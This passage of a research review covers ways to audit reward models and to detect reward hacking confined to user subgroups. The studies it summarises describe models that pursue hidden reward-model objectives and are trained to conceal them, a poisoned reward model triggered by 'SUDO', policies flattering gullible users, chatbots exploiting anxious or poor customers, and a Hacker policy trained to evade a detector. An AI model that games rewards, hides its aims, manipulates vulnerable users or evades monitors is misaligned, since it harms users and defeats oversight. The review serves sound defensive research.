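The quotations led the researchers to test a broader feature that they wrote themselves, false but believable details about an event that never happened. This feature raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of pairs. Training a policy on these scores would strongly encourage it to make things up when users ask about events that didn't happen.

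The conspiracy results come closest to the cases discussed earlier. The users in these prompts say they want their belief affirmed, and the reward model gives extra points to answers that praise their vigilance. On requests for help with unethical behaviour, it gives extra points to a refusal followed by tips. One rewritten answer declines to explain how to sneak into a concert and then lists the mistakes that get people noticed.

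### How much does the context matter?

Wang and colleagues checked their method by measuring seven formatting preferences on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and on 64 prompts asking for a how-to guide to an everyday task. Putting the answer in a list changed the reward by 0.02 ± 0.14 points on the broad mixture but raised it by 2.30 ± 0.28 points on the how-to prompts. A 2.30-point lead corresponds to a 91% preference for the list version under the Bradley-Terry formula.

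If how-to prompts were 2% of the mixture, this whole effect would add only 0.05 points to the average, well within the margin of error. To look for context-bound preferences, a team should therefore estimate the difference between contexts:

R(A on the subgroup's prompts) − R(A on other prompts)

For lists, the value is about 2.28, with a margin of roughly 0.31. Numbered steps often suit a how-to guide, so the example may not be an error, and the team would still need a reference standard to judge it.

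The same calculation could test for errors confined to subgroups of people, which the 20 topics don't cover. In the therapy simulation by Williams and colleagues, for example, the feature would be "encourages the user's plan". An auditor could give the reward model the same conversation with a gullible and an independent user profile, and check whether encouragement gets a higher reward with the gullible one. This works only if the reward model takes the profile as input.

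### Where the search is blind

A fault that the judge shares with the reward model goes unreported, because the judge prefers the version with the fault and J(A) rises above 0.5. Wang and colleagues think the choice of judge matters little as long as it is capable and aligned, and they publish random examples so that readers can check its verdicts. I find most of these verdicts convincing. A more debatable one is that the judge marked down advice to see a professional in replies to people who believe, for instance, that aircraft trails are a plot to control the population. A clinician might want to keep that advice for the few who are in real distress.

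The topics also limit what the search can find. One of the 20, requests for criticism of the user's own writing, would include the first novels from earlier sections, but it produced none of the 17 candidates. Skywork-V2-8B may not overrate praise. But the judge may also have favored the praise, or the problem may affect first novels and go undetected because the topic also covers cover letters and school essays.

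A third explanation is that all the sampled answers were full of praise. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of failure by adding known biases to a reward model, such as extra points for section headers. The language model usually suggested the right feature when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't, even with a lot of noise in the rewards. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. Later rounds of variation can reach features missing from the samples, but only by luck, as happened with triple spaces.

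A language model wrote the prompts, so they may not resemble what real users type. The researchers audited only one family of reward models because the judge was expensive.

### The auditing game

Nobody knows how many biases Skywork-V2-8B has, so the share that the search found can't be calculated. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the biases themselves. They audited a policy built from Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than a reward model, but the policy behaved as if it had been optimised against a reward model with 52 known faults.

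Most of the faults they describe apply only in a narrow context:

- recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong
- Python code scores higher if variable names follow the convention of other languages
- poems score higher if the last stanza is about the poem itself
- answers that mention a country score higher if they give its population in brackets
- answers that recommend seeing a doctor score lower

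All 52 biases are fictional. The researchers generated articles, memos and abstracts about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them, and continued the model's training on these documents. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five without being rewarded for them, so it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

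Researchers measured a context-bound behaviour by dividing the number of replies that exploited a bias by the number in which the bias could have applied. If 1% of requests were for recipes and half of those recipes contained misplaced chocolate, the rate would be 50%, compared with 0.5% over all replies.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to list over 90% of the biases and explain why the model wrote poems about poems.

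| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, and in practice only the model's replies | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Only the model's replies | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

One researcher on Team 1 solved the game with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into recognisable features. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of the active features responded to text about reward-model biases. The training texts that activated this feature most strongly were the invented documents. Team 2 found the same feature after cataloguing the model's odd habits.

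Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the start of the model's replies, using words that suggested private notes about what not to mention, and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team phrases to search for in the data. The team found the relevant data slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name that kept recurring, a method unlikely to work elsewhere. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biases.

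Access to the data seems to have made the difference, although four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are little evidence. The successful teams all found documents that stated the biases outright. Only one in 10,000 of their texts did so, but finding one was enough. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that these documents may have made the game too easy for teams with the data, and that training the model not to reveal what the teams were looking for may have made it unrealistically hard for the other team. Preference data contain no such documents, so if annotators overpraise first novels, the only trace is in which replies they chose, spread over many comparisons.

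A reward model is easier to audit than this policy in one respect, because it does not conceal its biases. Anyone who suspects that it favors recipes with chocolate can add chocolate to a hundred recipes and check whether the scores rise. The hard part is still suspecting the bias in the first place.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B for others to practise on. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Questioning their model was less likely to reveal its biases. One of the original techniques, which has the model continue a text describing "the assistant" from the outside, revealed the biases in 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's model but almost never on the new one.

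A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features was active during quite different faults, whether the model was recommending films, adding populations or using needless decimal places. But in the original Llama the feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the replicators ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised it.

### Shortcuts, explanations and triggers

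Other methods start from the preference data or from single scores. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so that the pattern is easy to count. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label, and a second test on held-out data removes chance associations. To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, the method edits the pattern out of the text and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

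The last step is needed because models trained on the same data can differ in which patterns they rely on. On a task where models decide whether two sentences contradict each other, the word "never" raises the odds of the label "contradiction" nearly threefold. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, but only BERT relied on patterns linked to contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to RewardBench 2, but only the discovery and the statistical tests. The patterns they found there are therefore leads about the data and don't yet show whether any reward model relies on them.

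To find shortcuts that apply only in some contexts, it makes sense to run such a search separately on each subset of a benchmark. For example, if the preferred reply is a refusal in 90% of the safety pairs and 10% of an equal number of other pairs, refusals are preferred in half of all pairs, and a test on the pooled data finds nothing.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain individual scores. The model reads two replies and names behaviours that might explain why one received a higher reward. To check an explanation, the method adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its reward. Of the explanations from the best explainer for each of three reward models, 41% to 48% passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. A quarter would pass if the edits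 raised or lowered the reward at random, so any single explanation deserves little trust.

Counting explanations over many pairs from one subgroup could still be informative. But to turn the explanations into a list of biases, He and colleagues select behaviours that seem unrelated to the quality of the reply. This would include triple spaces but might exclude "supports the user's plans", because that is good in most conversations.

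A reward model can also have an error that depends on a single word. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines reward models whose training data was deliberately poisoned so that they reverse their preferences whenever the prompt contains "SUDO". These models appear normal on ordinary test data. The paper trains a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to recognise pairs in which a preference has flipped, and reports that it works much better than one trained on the model's raw activations. But the classifier learns from examples of flipped pairs, so it is most useful to someone who already has a good idea of the trigger.

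### What reward models memorise

A reward model may do well on a subgroup's comparisons only because it has seen them before. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure this for each pair of replies:

memorisation = P(correct if the pair was in the training data) − P(correct if it wasn't)

To estimate it, they trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of the same dataset, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. They did this with PRISM and with the English part of Community Alignment. A shorter test with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

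The researchers found that training raised the probability of a correct prediction most on pairs where people had a strong preference, but the reward models didn't detect strong preferences in new pairs. This is nearly the opposite of the ideal, in which a reward model generalises to the obvious cases and memorises only the difficult ones.

In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which chatbots had written the replies. The reward models learned to associate a chatbot's style with being preferred. When somebody chose a reply from a generally unpopular chatbot, the models often predicted the wrong choice unless they had been trained on that pair. This presumably hurts groups with unusual favourites most, such as the PRISM participants in Africa, who ranked Mistral-7b much higher than other participants did.

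In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed. But almost all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education, so the gap could come from education or from something else about that round.

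A team that checked accuracy on the training data would have missed most of this gap. Testing on new comparisons from the same annotators might not reveal it either, since the reward model could have learned their habits. Verhoeven and colleagues put all of each person's comparisons in the same split of the data, and an audit by population should do the same.

### Accuracy by dialect and demographic group

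Dialect is a good test case because it can change without changing a text's meaning. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) uses matching texts in Standard American English and other varieties, including African American English. The reward models it tested scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in the standard variety. When the words were part of a full reasoning problem, the models penalised the dialect instead, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. An audit that scored only single words would therefore have got the direction of the bias wrong for full problems.

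Yang also shows that dialect is a subgroup that can be detected from a language model's internal activity. A simple classifier used this activity to identify whether a problem was in African American or Standard American English, with at least 99% accuracy for each of the nine models tested.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports results for the reward model Beaver on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes about demographic groups. Beaver is correct on a question if it gives the right answer the highest score, and random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

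| Group that the question is about | Correct |
|---|---|
| Italian (nationality) | 55.0% |
| British (nationality) | 50.0% |
| American (nationality) | 43.3% |
| Nigerian (nationality) | 37.5% |
| Asian (nationality) | 33.0% |
| Asian (race) | 50.2% |
| Black (race) | 48.4% |
| Jewish (race) | 40.0% |

The differences in accuracy across all 48 groups are larger than chance would explain (p < 0.01). But accuracy for "Asian" is 33% in the questions about nationality and 50% in those about race, so a group's accuracy depends heavily on which questions mention it. BBQ also builds many questions from the same templates, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. These results cover groups mentioned in the questions, and measuring how well the reward model predicts what Nigerian or Jewish users want would require comparisons from those users.

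A reward model may also be accurate on English comparisons but much less accurate on Hindi ones. Translating the English prompts into Hindi would test how well the model handles the language, but not how well it handles the questions Hindi speakers ask or the answers they prefer.

### After a clean audit

An audit checks a limited set of replies, so it can miss a rare, high-scoring reply that training then makes common. Suppose the starting model gives some harmful reply once in 100,000 answers to the subgroup's prompts, and the reward model scores it three points above the usual reply. An audit of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. By the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.25, that reply would make up 62% of the answers. Training can reward the reply only after sampling it, but a run that samples a million answers to such prompts would produce it about ten times.

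The same formula also helps rank the errors an audit finds. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of its reward model's biases, because the replies they favor are too different from anything it writes. If triple spaces occur in one answer in a million and add 0.41 points to the reward, training raises their frequency to about five in a million. Praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance already appeared in 33% of answers, and a one-point reward advantage would raise that to 96%. The praise therefore deserves attention first, even though it is the less bizarre finding.

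A team can also audit answers closer to those that training will produce. For each of 200 prompts from the subgroup, it could sample 1,000 answers, keep the one with the highest reward, and check only those 200 against the reference standard. Choosing the best of 1,000 moves the answers a KL divergence of up to 5.9 from the starting model, further than the 4.3 of the flattering policy in the earlier example. The one-in-100,000 reply would appear about twice in these 200,000 samples, and with its three-point lead it would probably be among the answers kept. A reply ten times rarer would probably not appear.

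## How is subgroup exploitation detected in the trained policy?

When a team audits a reward model, it has to guess which replies training will make common. Once training has started, the team can look at the replies the policy actually gives. It can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and compare each one with the starting model.

Several kinds of evidence can reveal exploitation, but researchers have tested most of them only on failures that affect all prompts. A method that works when 40% of replies are exploitative may be of little use when only 2% are.

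### Following each subgroup through training

The most direct evidence is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a recent example for whole training runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, while the model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Language models grade MindEval, but the score also fell under a second grader, from 3.85 to 3.54.

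MindEval rates five aspects of a reply. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, the rating for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77, while the other four fell by 0.12 to 0.25. A team can also break the score down by subgroup to find where the policy got worse.

Here is an invented case in which only the subgroup's curves diverge. At each checkpoint of the writing assistant's training, editors compare the new answers with the starting model's:

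| Training step | Change in proxy reward, everyone | Win rate, everyone | Change in proxy reward, first novels | Win rate, first novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +0.4 | 51% | +0.5 | 53% |
| 400 | +0.6 | 53% | +1.1 | 52% |
| 600 | +0.8 | 54% | +1.8 | 47% |
| 800 | +0.9 | 55% | +2.4 | 44% |

Across all requests, the proxy reward and the win rate both rise from start to finish. For first novels, the win rate starts to fall after step 200 while the proxy reward keeps rising. First novels are 2% of requests, so their nine-point fall lowers the overall win rate by only 0.18 points.

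The team also needs a rule for deciding when a curve has turned. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules in a simulated cloud platform that runs many training jobs. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked a little after halfway and then declined, while in the rest it rose until the end.

| Rule for stopping a run | Hacking runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
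| Training loss has levelled off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| The run is 65% complete | 100% | 64.5% |
| An outside evaluation has fallen twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |

Training loss, which the training algorithm minimises and engineers routinely watch, did poorly partly because Zhang and colleagues simulated it to level off at about the same stage in hacking and healthy runs. The near-perfect result for the outside evaluation also depends on synthetic curves with little noise. With the noisiest evaluations they tried, the rule based on it caught 69.6% of the hacking runs and stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones.

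Each simulated run had one overall score, so the experiment doesn't cover subgroups. The largest simulated drop in quality was 0.3. If a drop of that size affected only 2% of prompts, the overall score would fall by 0.006, which is less than the lowest noise level tested.

Applying the rule to each subgroup separately avoids that dilution but produces many false alarms. If a subgroup's quality isn't changing, three successive measurements will still fall twice in a row a sixth of the time by chance. Over six measurements, this happens at least once in about half of such subgroups. The team should therefore also require a decline larger than the sampling error and confirm it on new prompts.

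The checks have to continue until training ends, because a team that stops halfway through could miss exploitation that appears late. Beigi and colleagues tracked three kinds of reward hacking. When the policy cheated on coding tests, the proxy reward and true performance diverged early and abruptly. With sycophancy, they rose together for a long time before diverging.

### Looking for the largest changes

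Separate curves require a list of subgroups and a lot of labels. A cheaper approach is to sort the training prompts by how much training has changed the replies. For each prompt x, the team samples replies y from the trained policy π and the starting model π_ref, and calculates

reward gain = average reward under π − average reward under π_ref

divergence = average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the replies from π

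Neither measure needs human labels, and the team calculates both for each prompt, so the subgroup's small share doesn't dilute them. In the earlier flattery example, the divergence was 4.3 on the affected prompts, but they added only 0.09 to the average. If 200 of 10,000 prompts are like this and the divergence on nearly all the others is below 1, someone who reads the 100 prompts with the largest divergence will see almost nothing but flattery.

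A large change is often an improvement, so a high place on the list is only a reason to read a reply. Longer replies also tend to have more divergence, so the team should compare them with replies of similar length. A small but harmful change, such as the loss of one warning about a medicine, may never rank near the top.

Reward gains have a further problem, because a gain of three points can mean more on one prompt than on another. Beigi and colleagues adjust for this with a measure of excess reward:

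excess reward = (policy's reply − preferred reply) / |preferred reply − rejected reply|

Each term is the reward of that reply, and negative results count as zero. If the reply people preferred scored 2 and the rejected one scored 1, a new reply that scores 5 has an excess of 3. If the rejected reply scored −1, the excess is only 1. The measure works only for prompts with a labelled pair.

They use excess reward to choose training examples for a detector, not to search for subgroups. No published work seems to test either measure on exploitation confined to a subgroup, although both follow naturally from the theory.

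### Changing only the user

If the team suspects that the policy treats some users differently, it can give the policy the same conversation twice and change only one fact about the user. Williams and colleagues did this in the therapy simulation when they altered the character traits in a user's profile. Comparing the result with the starting model shows how much of the difference comes from training. With h for the rate of harmful replies,

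targeting = [h(trained, vulnerable) − h(starting, vulnerable)] − [h(trained, other) − h(starting, other)]

For example, training might raise the rate from 2% to 40% for gullible users and from 1% to 4% for independent ones. The targeting effect is then 38 − 3 = 35 percentage points. With 100 conversations in each of the four conditions, the margin of error is about 11 points.

The team writes the conversations, so it can make half of the users gullible even if such users are rare in practice. But somebody has to guess which user trait the policy exploits. In the simulation where users differed only in their favourite colour, the policy learned to exploit one colour group. A test that varied only the user's age or job would probably have missed this.

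Jiang and colleagues applied the same formula to customer-service chatbots, but compared each model with and without a hidden sales goal rather than before and after training. To attribute any change to the goal, they used only decisions on which at least 80% of a model's clear answers agreed when it had no goal. Two language models labelled the resulting 619,600 replies, and people checked 300 of them.

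An overt goal raised GPT-5.4-mini's use of the customer's finances as a sales argument by 6.7 points less for customers short of money than for matched customers with plenty. Without this comparison, the model's promotion of the operator's option in 31.3% of its replies under that goal might have suggested that it took advantage of vulnerable customers.

The effect also varied with the instruction. When the researchers told the models to hide their goal and write like a neutral adviser, the open models promoted it about half as often. Anxious customers no longer got worse treatment than calm ones. The effect for customers short of money was almost unchanged, at 10.2 points, so an auditor who tested only anxiety would have missed it.

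### When an auditor has only the conversation

A regulator or a customer usually can't rerun a company's model with a different user, so Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors that need only the conversation. The detectors classify whether a reply that promotes an option uses the customer's situation to do so. Telling an anxious customer that the voucher will bring peace of mind would count, but only explaining the voucher's terms would not.

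The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when given the customer's message too, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%. The researchers trained the detectors only on replies from the open models, but the best one worked about as well on replies from the GPT and Gemini models.

The detector did worse on the open models' replies to vulnerable customers, where detection mattered most. It missed 15.0% to 28.6% of the exploitative arguments in those replies, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8.1% to 15.8% for the matched customers. The researchers suspect this is because a sentence that comforts an anxious customer shares most of its words with one that exploits the anxiety.

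In another test, the researchers replaced the customer's statement with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. No detector that reads only the reply can do better than chance on such pairs, but one that read both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time.

The detector also performs worse on a vulnerability that was missing from its training data. When trained on three vulnerabilities and tested on the fourth, it had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the same number of examples covering all four. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random exploitative reply as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance.

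These detectors, unlike most others, have been tested on behaviour aimed at particular users. But the behaviour came from an instruction, and a policy that learned it from ratings might use different wording.

### Detectors on internal activity

A reward model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes before producing a score, can contain information that the score leaves out. InfoRM, a 2024 method, trains a reward model to compress each reply into a few features relevant to people's preferences. Replies from an overoptimised policy often appeared as outliers among these compressed representations, so a growing number of outliers could be a warning sign of overoptimisation.

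Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that the policy's hidden states also reflect preferences. On average, two replies had more similar hidden states if people had labelled both as preferred or both as rejected. Replies with more similar states also tended to have closer rewards. They use this finding to keep the reward model up to date during training, not to detect exploitation, but it gives some reason to look for signs of exploitation inside the policy too.

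Beigi and colleagues go further and train a detector by making it compete with a policy:

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection.
2. A small classifier called the Auditor takes the reward model's internal activity for a reply and estimates the probability that the reply is genuinely good.
3. The Auditor's training examples of exploitation are Hacker replies with a high excess reward whose internal activity doesn't resemble the usual difference between a preferred and a rejected reply.
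4. The two continue to train against each other, so the Auditor has to recognise better-disguised replies.

The resemblance in step 3 is the cosine C between two directions in the reward model's internal activity. One runs from the rejected reply to the preferred reply, and the other runs from the rejected reply to the Hacker's reply. The method selects replies with a high value of (1 − C) × excess reward.

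The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative replies, all with high rewards. The rewards averaged 0.91 for the genuine replies and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, so they didn't help separate the two groups. The Auditor's estimate that a reply was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine replies and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

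Across sycophancy, padding and cheating on code, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine replies and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploitative ones. The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.82, but a detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same replies, so the error rates probably come from an easier test.

By the end of training without the Auditor, between 26% and 42% of the policy's replies were in the exploitative region, so these results provide little evidence about a behaviour that affects only 2% of replies. The Auditor was also much worse at detecting kinds of exploitation it had not been trained on. When trained on sycophancy or padding, it detected the other fairly well (AUC 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from code cheating was close to chance (0.55 to 0.62).

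The method has a more basic limit with the gullible users in the therapy simulation. They prefer the harmful replies, so a harmful reply from the policy would lie in the normal direction of preference and look genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover faults in the preference data themselves. The method is better suited to the case of first novels, if the reward model there overrates praise that readers' choices don't support.

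### Having a language model read the replies

A language model can also read the policy's replies during training and look for suspicious habits. Baldo and colleagues do this every five steps. They give a large model 32 replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their rewards. They also tell it which replies scored above the average for their prompt, because training will make those more common. The large model then describes at most one new habit that the reward model seems to favour, and a smaller model checks every later reply and deducts points from those that show the habit.

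The method found 20 such habits in the counselling run. Without the deductions, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Nobody had to name these habits in advance, but they were widespread across prompts. To avoid false alarms, the method accepts a habit only if it finds evidence in at least two of the 16 prompts in a sample. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the prompts, at least two of its prompts will appear in 4% of samples. Over 200 steps, this would happen once or twice, and the reader would still have to notice a pattern in four of the 32 replies. Drawing all 16 prompts from one subgroup at a time would solve the sampling problem.

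The search for exploits has to continue after the team fixes the faults it has found. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data to correct the habits they had discovered. The new reward model was no more accurate on its test set, and a policy trained on it exploited mostly different habits.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how accurately language models detect reward hacking. It combined examples from eleven public datasets and tested six fairly cheap language models on about 5,000 transcripts. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

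Only about half of those transcripts were clean, whereas in practice nearly all transcripts would be. This table shows what would happen if 2% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same. The language models' catch rates are estimates based on their overall accuracy, assuming exactly half of the transcripts were clean.

| Detector | Exploitative replies caught | Clean replies flagged | Correct flags if 2% are exploitative |
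|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, sycophancy | 91% | 6.8% | 22% |
| Auditor, padding | 93% | 4.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89% | 2.2% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 90% | 3.5% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 86% | 35.3% | 5% |

Even with the best of these detectors, more than half of the flags would be wrong, but a team can compare flag rates across subgroups instead of relying on individual flags. If every reply to first novelists were exploitative and all the others were clean, Gemini would flag 3.9% of replies overall, compared with 2.2% if none were exploitative. Among first novelists it would flag 89%, so a sample of 20 conversations would be enough to notice the problem. The detector may behave differently in that subgroup, so the team should also measure the flag rate for the starting model's replies to the same prompts and compare the two.

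The benchmark gives little direct evidence that this would work for flattery. Its main test covers padding, cheating on evaluations and similar behaviour, but leaves out the benchmark's sycophancy examples, which are all multiple-choice questions. None of the results compare groups of users. The four best detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts in which a model uses tools than on the other transcripts.

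Extra training doesn't reliably improve detection. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on all but one source of transcripts and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but on one source it fell from 0.87 to 0.73. When they trained the model on multiple-choice questions instead, its AUC was almost perfect on new questions of that kind but 0.49 on ordinary transcripts. A detector trained on known cases of flattery therefore may not recognise a different kind of exploitation.

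### Writing the strategy out in words

Prompt optimisation makes a learned strategy easier to inspect. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and rewrites its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. One such method, GEPA, works like this:

1. A language model answers a set of prompts under the current instructions, and the reward function scores the answers.
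2. A second language model reads the answers and scores, and writes instructions that should earn more.
3. The method keeps the instructions with the best results and repeats the process.

If the reward favours bad behaviour, the new instructions will usually include a plain-English request for it. Researchers tested this on simulated users who asked about false or speculative ideas, such as being under secret surveillance. Stored memories showed whether each user tended to follow an AI's advice without checking it. The reward favoured agreement with the trusting users and disagreement with the sceptical ones.

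One set of optimised instructions described the whole strategy, which was to look through the memories for signs of trust, confirm the beliefs of trusting users and refute those of sceptics. The written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward rarely mentioned a user's trust, although these models treated the two groups differently. When the researchers removed the instructions that depended on trust, the targeted flattery stopped.

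This is one of the few tests on behaviour aimed at a particular group, but it shows what the reward encourages, which may differ from what a given policy has learned. Letting the second model read conversations from the trained policy narrows this gap. In two of the three settings the researchers tried, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some learned strategies may be hard to put into words. The instructions may also omit bad behaviour that the model already showed at the start.

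The basic method would probably miss exploitation of a rare subgroup. If flattering 2% of users raises the reward in their conversations by three points, the average reward rises by 0.06. With the spread assumed earlier, that is about the same as the standard error from 1,000 conversations, so the method could easily discard the relevant instruction. The team could instead run it on a mixture in which half the users come from the suspected subgroup.

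### Combining the signals

Requiring two detectors to agree can remove many false alarms. If the Auditor and Gemini made independent errors at the rates in the table, they would both flag 81% of exploitative replies and only 0.15% of clean ones. With 2% of replies exploitative, 92% of the joint flags would be correct. Both could wrongly flag a reply that gives deserved praise, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent and the real figure would be lower.

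It makes more sense to use the methods in sequence. Sorting prompts by reward gain and divergence takes little enough compute to run on the whole training set, and can suggest a subgroup that nobody had thought of. Counting a detector's flags within that subgroup gives a second indication. If the suspected cue is a fact about the user, the team can use matched conversations to test whether changing that fact changes the replies. Finally, the team needs the reference standard to find out whether the new replies are worse.

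For the writing assistant, the list might contain many manuscripts whose authors say they have never written a novel before. The team could change that sentence to "this is my fifth novel" and leave the manuscript unchanged. If the trained policy then gives less praise, and the starting model doesn't, training has taught the policy to respond to the sentence. Editors would still have to judge whether the extra praise is undeserved.

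All of this depends on test prompts that contain the cue. The therapy chatbot's behaviour didn't appear in its replies to the benchmarks because they had no user profiles, so even an excellent detector couldn't have found it there. Part of the test set should therefore come from the same source as the training prompts, with the profiles, memories, earlier messages and tool results left in. The policy shouldn't have trained on these prompts, or the results may reflect memorised replies.

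These prompts can include cues that nobody would think to write, such as a favourite colour. A random sample would still contain few prompts from a small subgroup, so the team should screen a large number with the cheap measures and sample more heavily where those measures suggest a problem. A company that keeps training on new ratings also has to update the test set, because new users and product features introduce cues missing from the old prompts.
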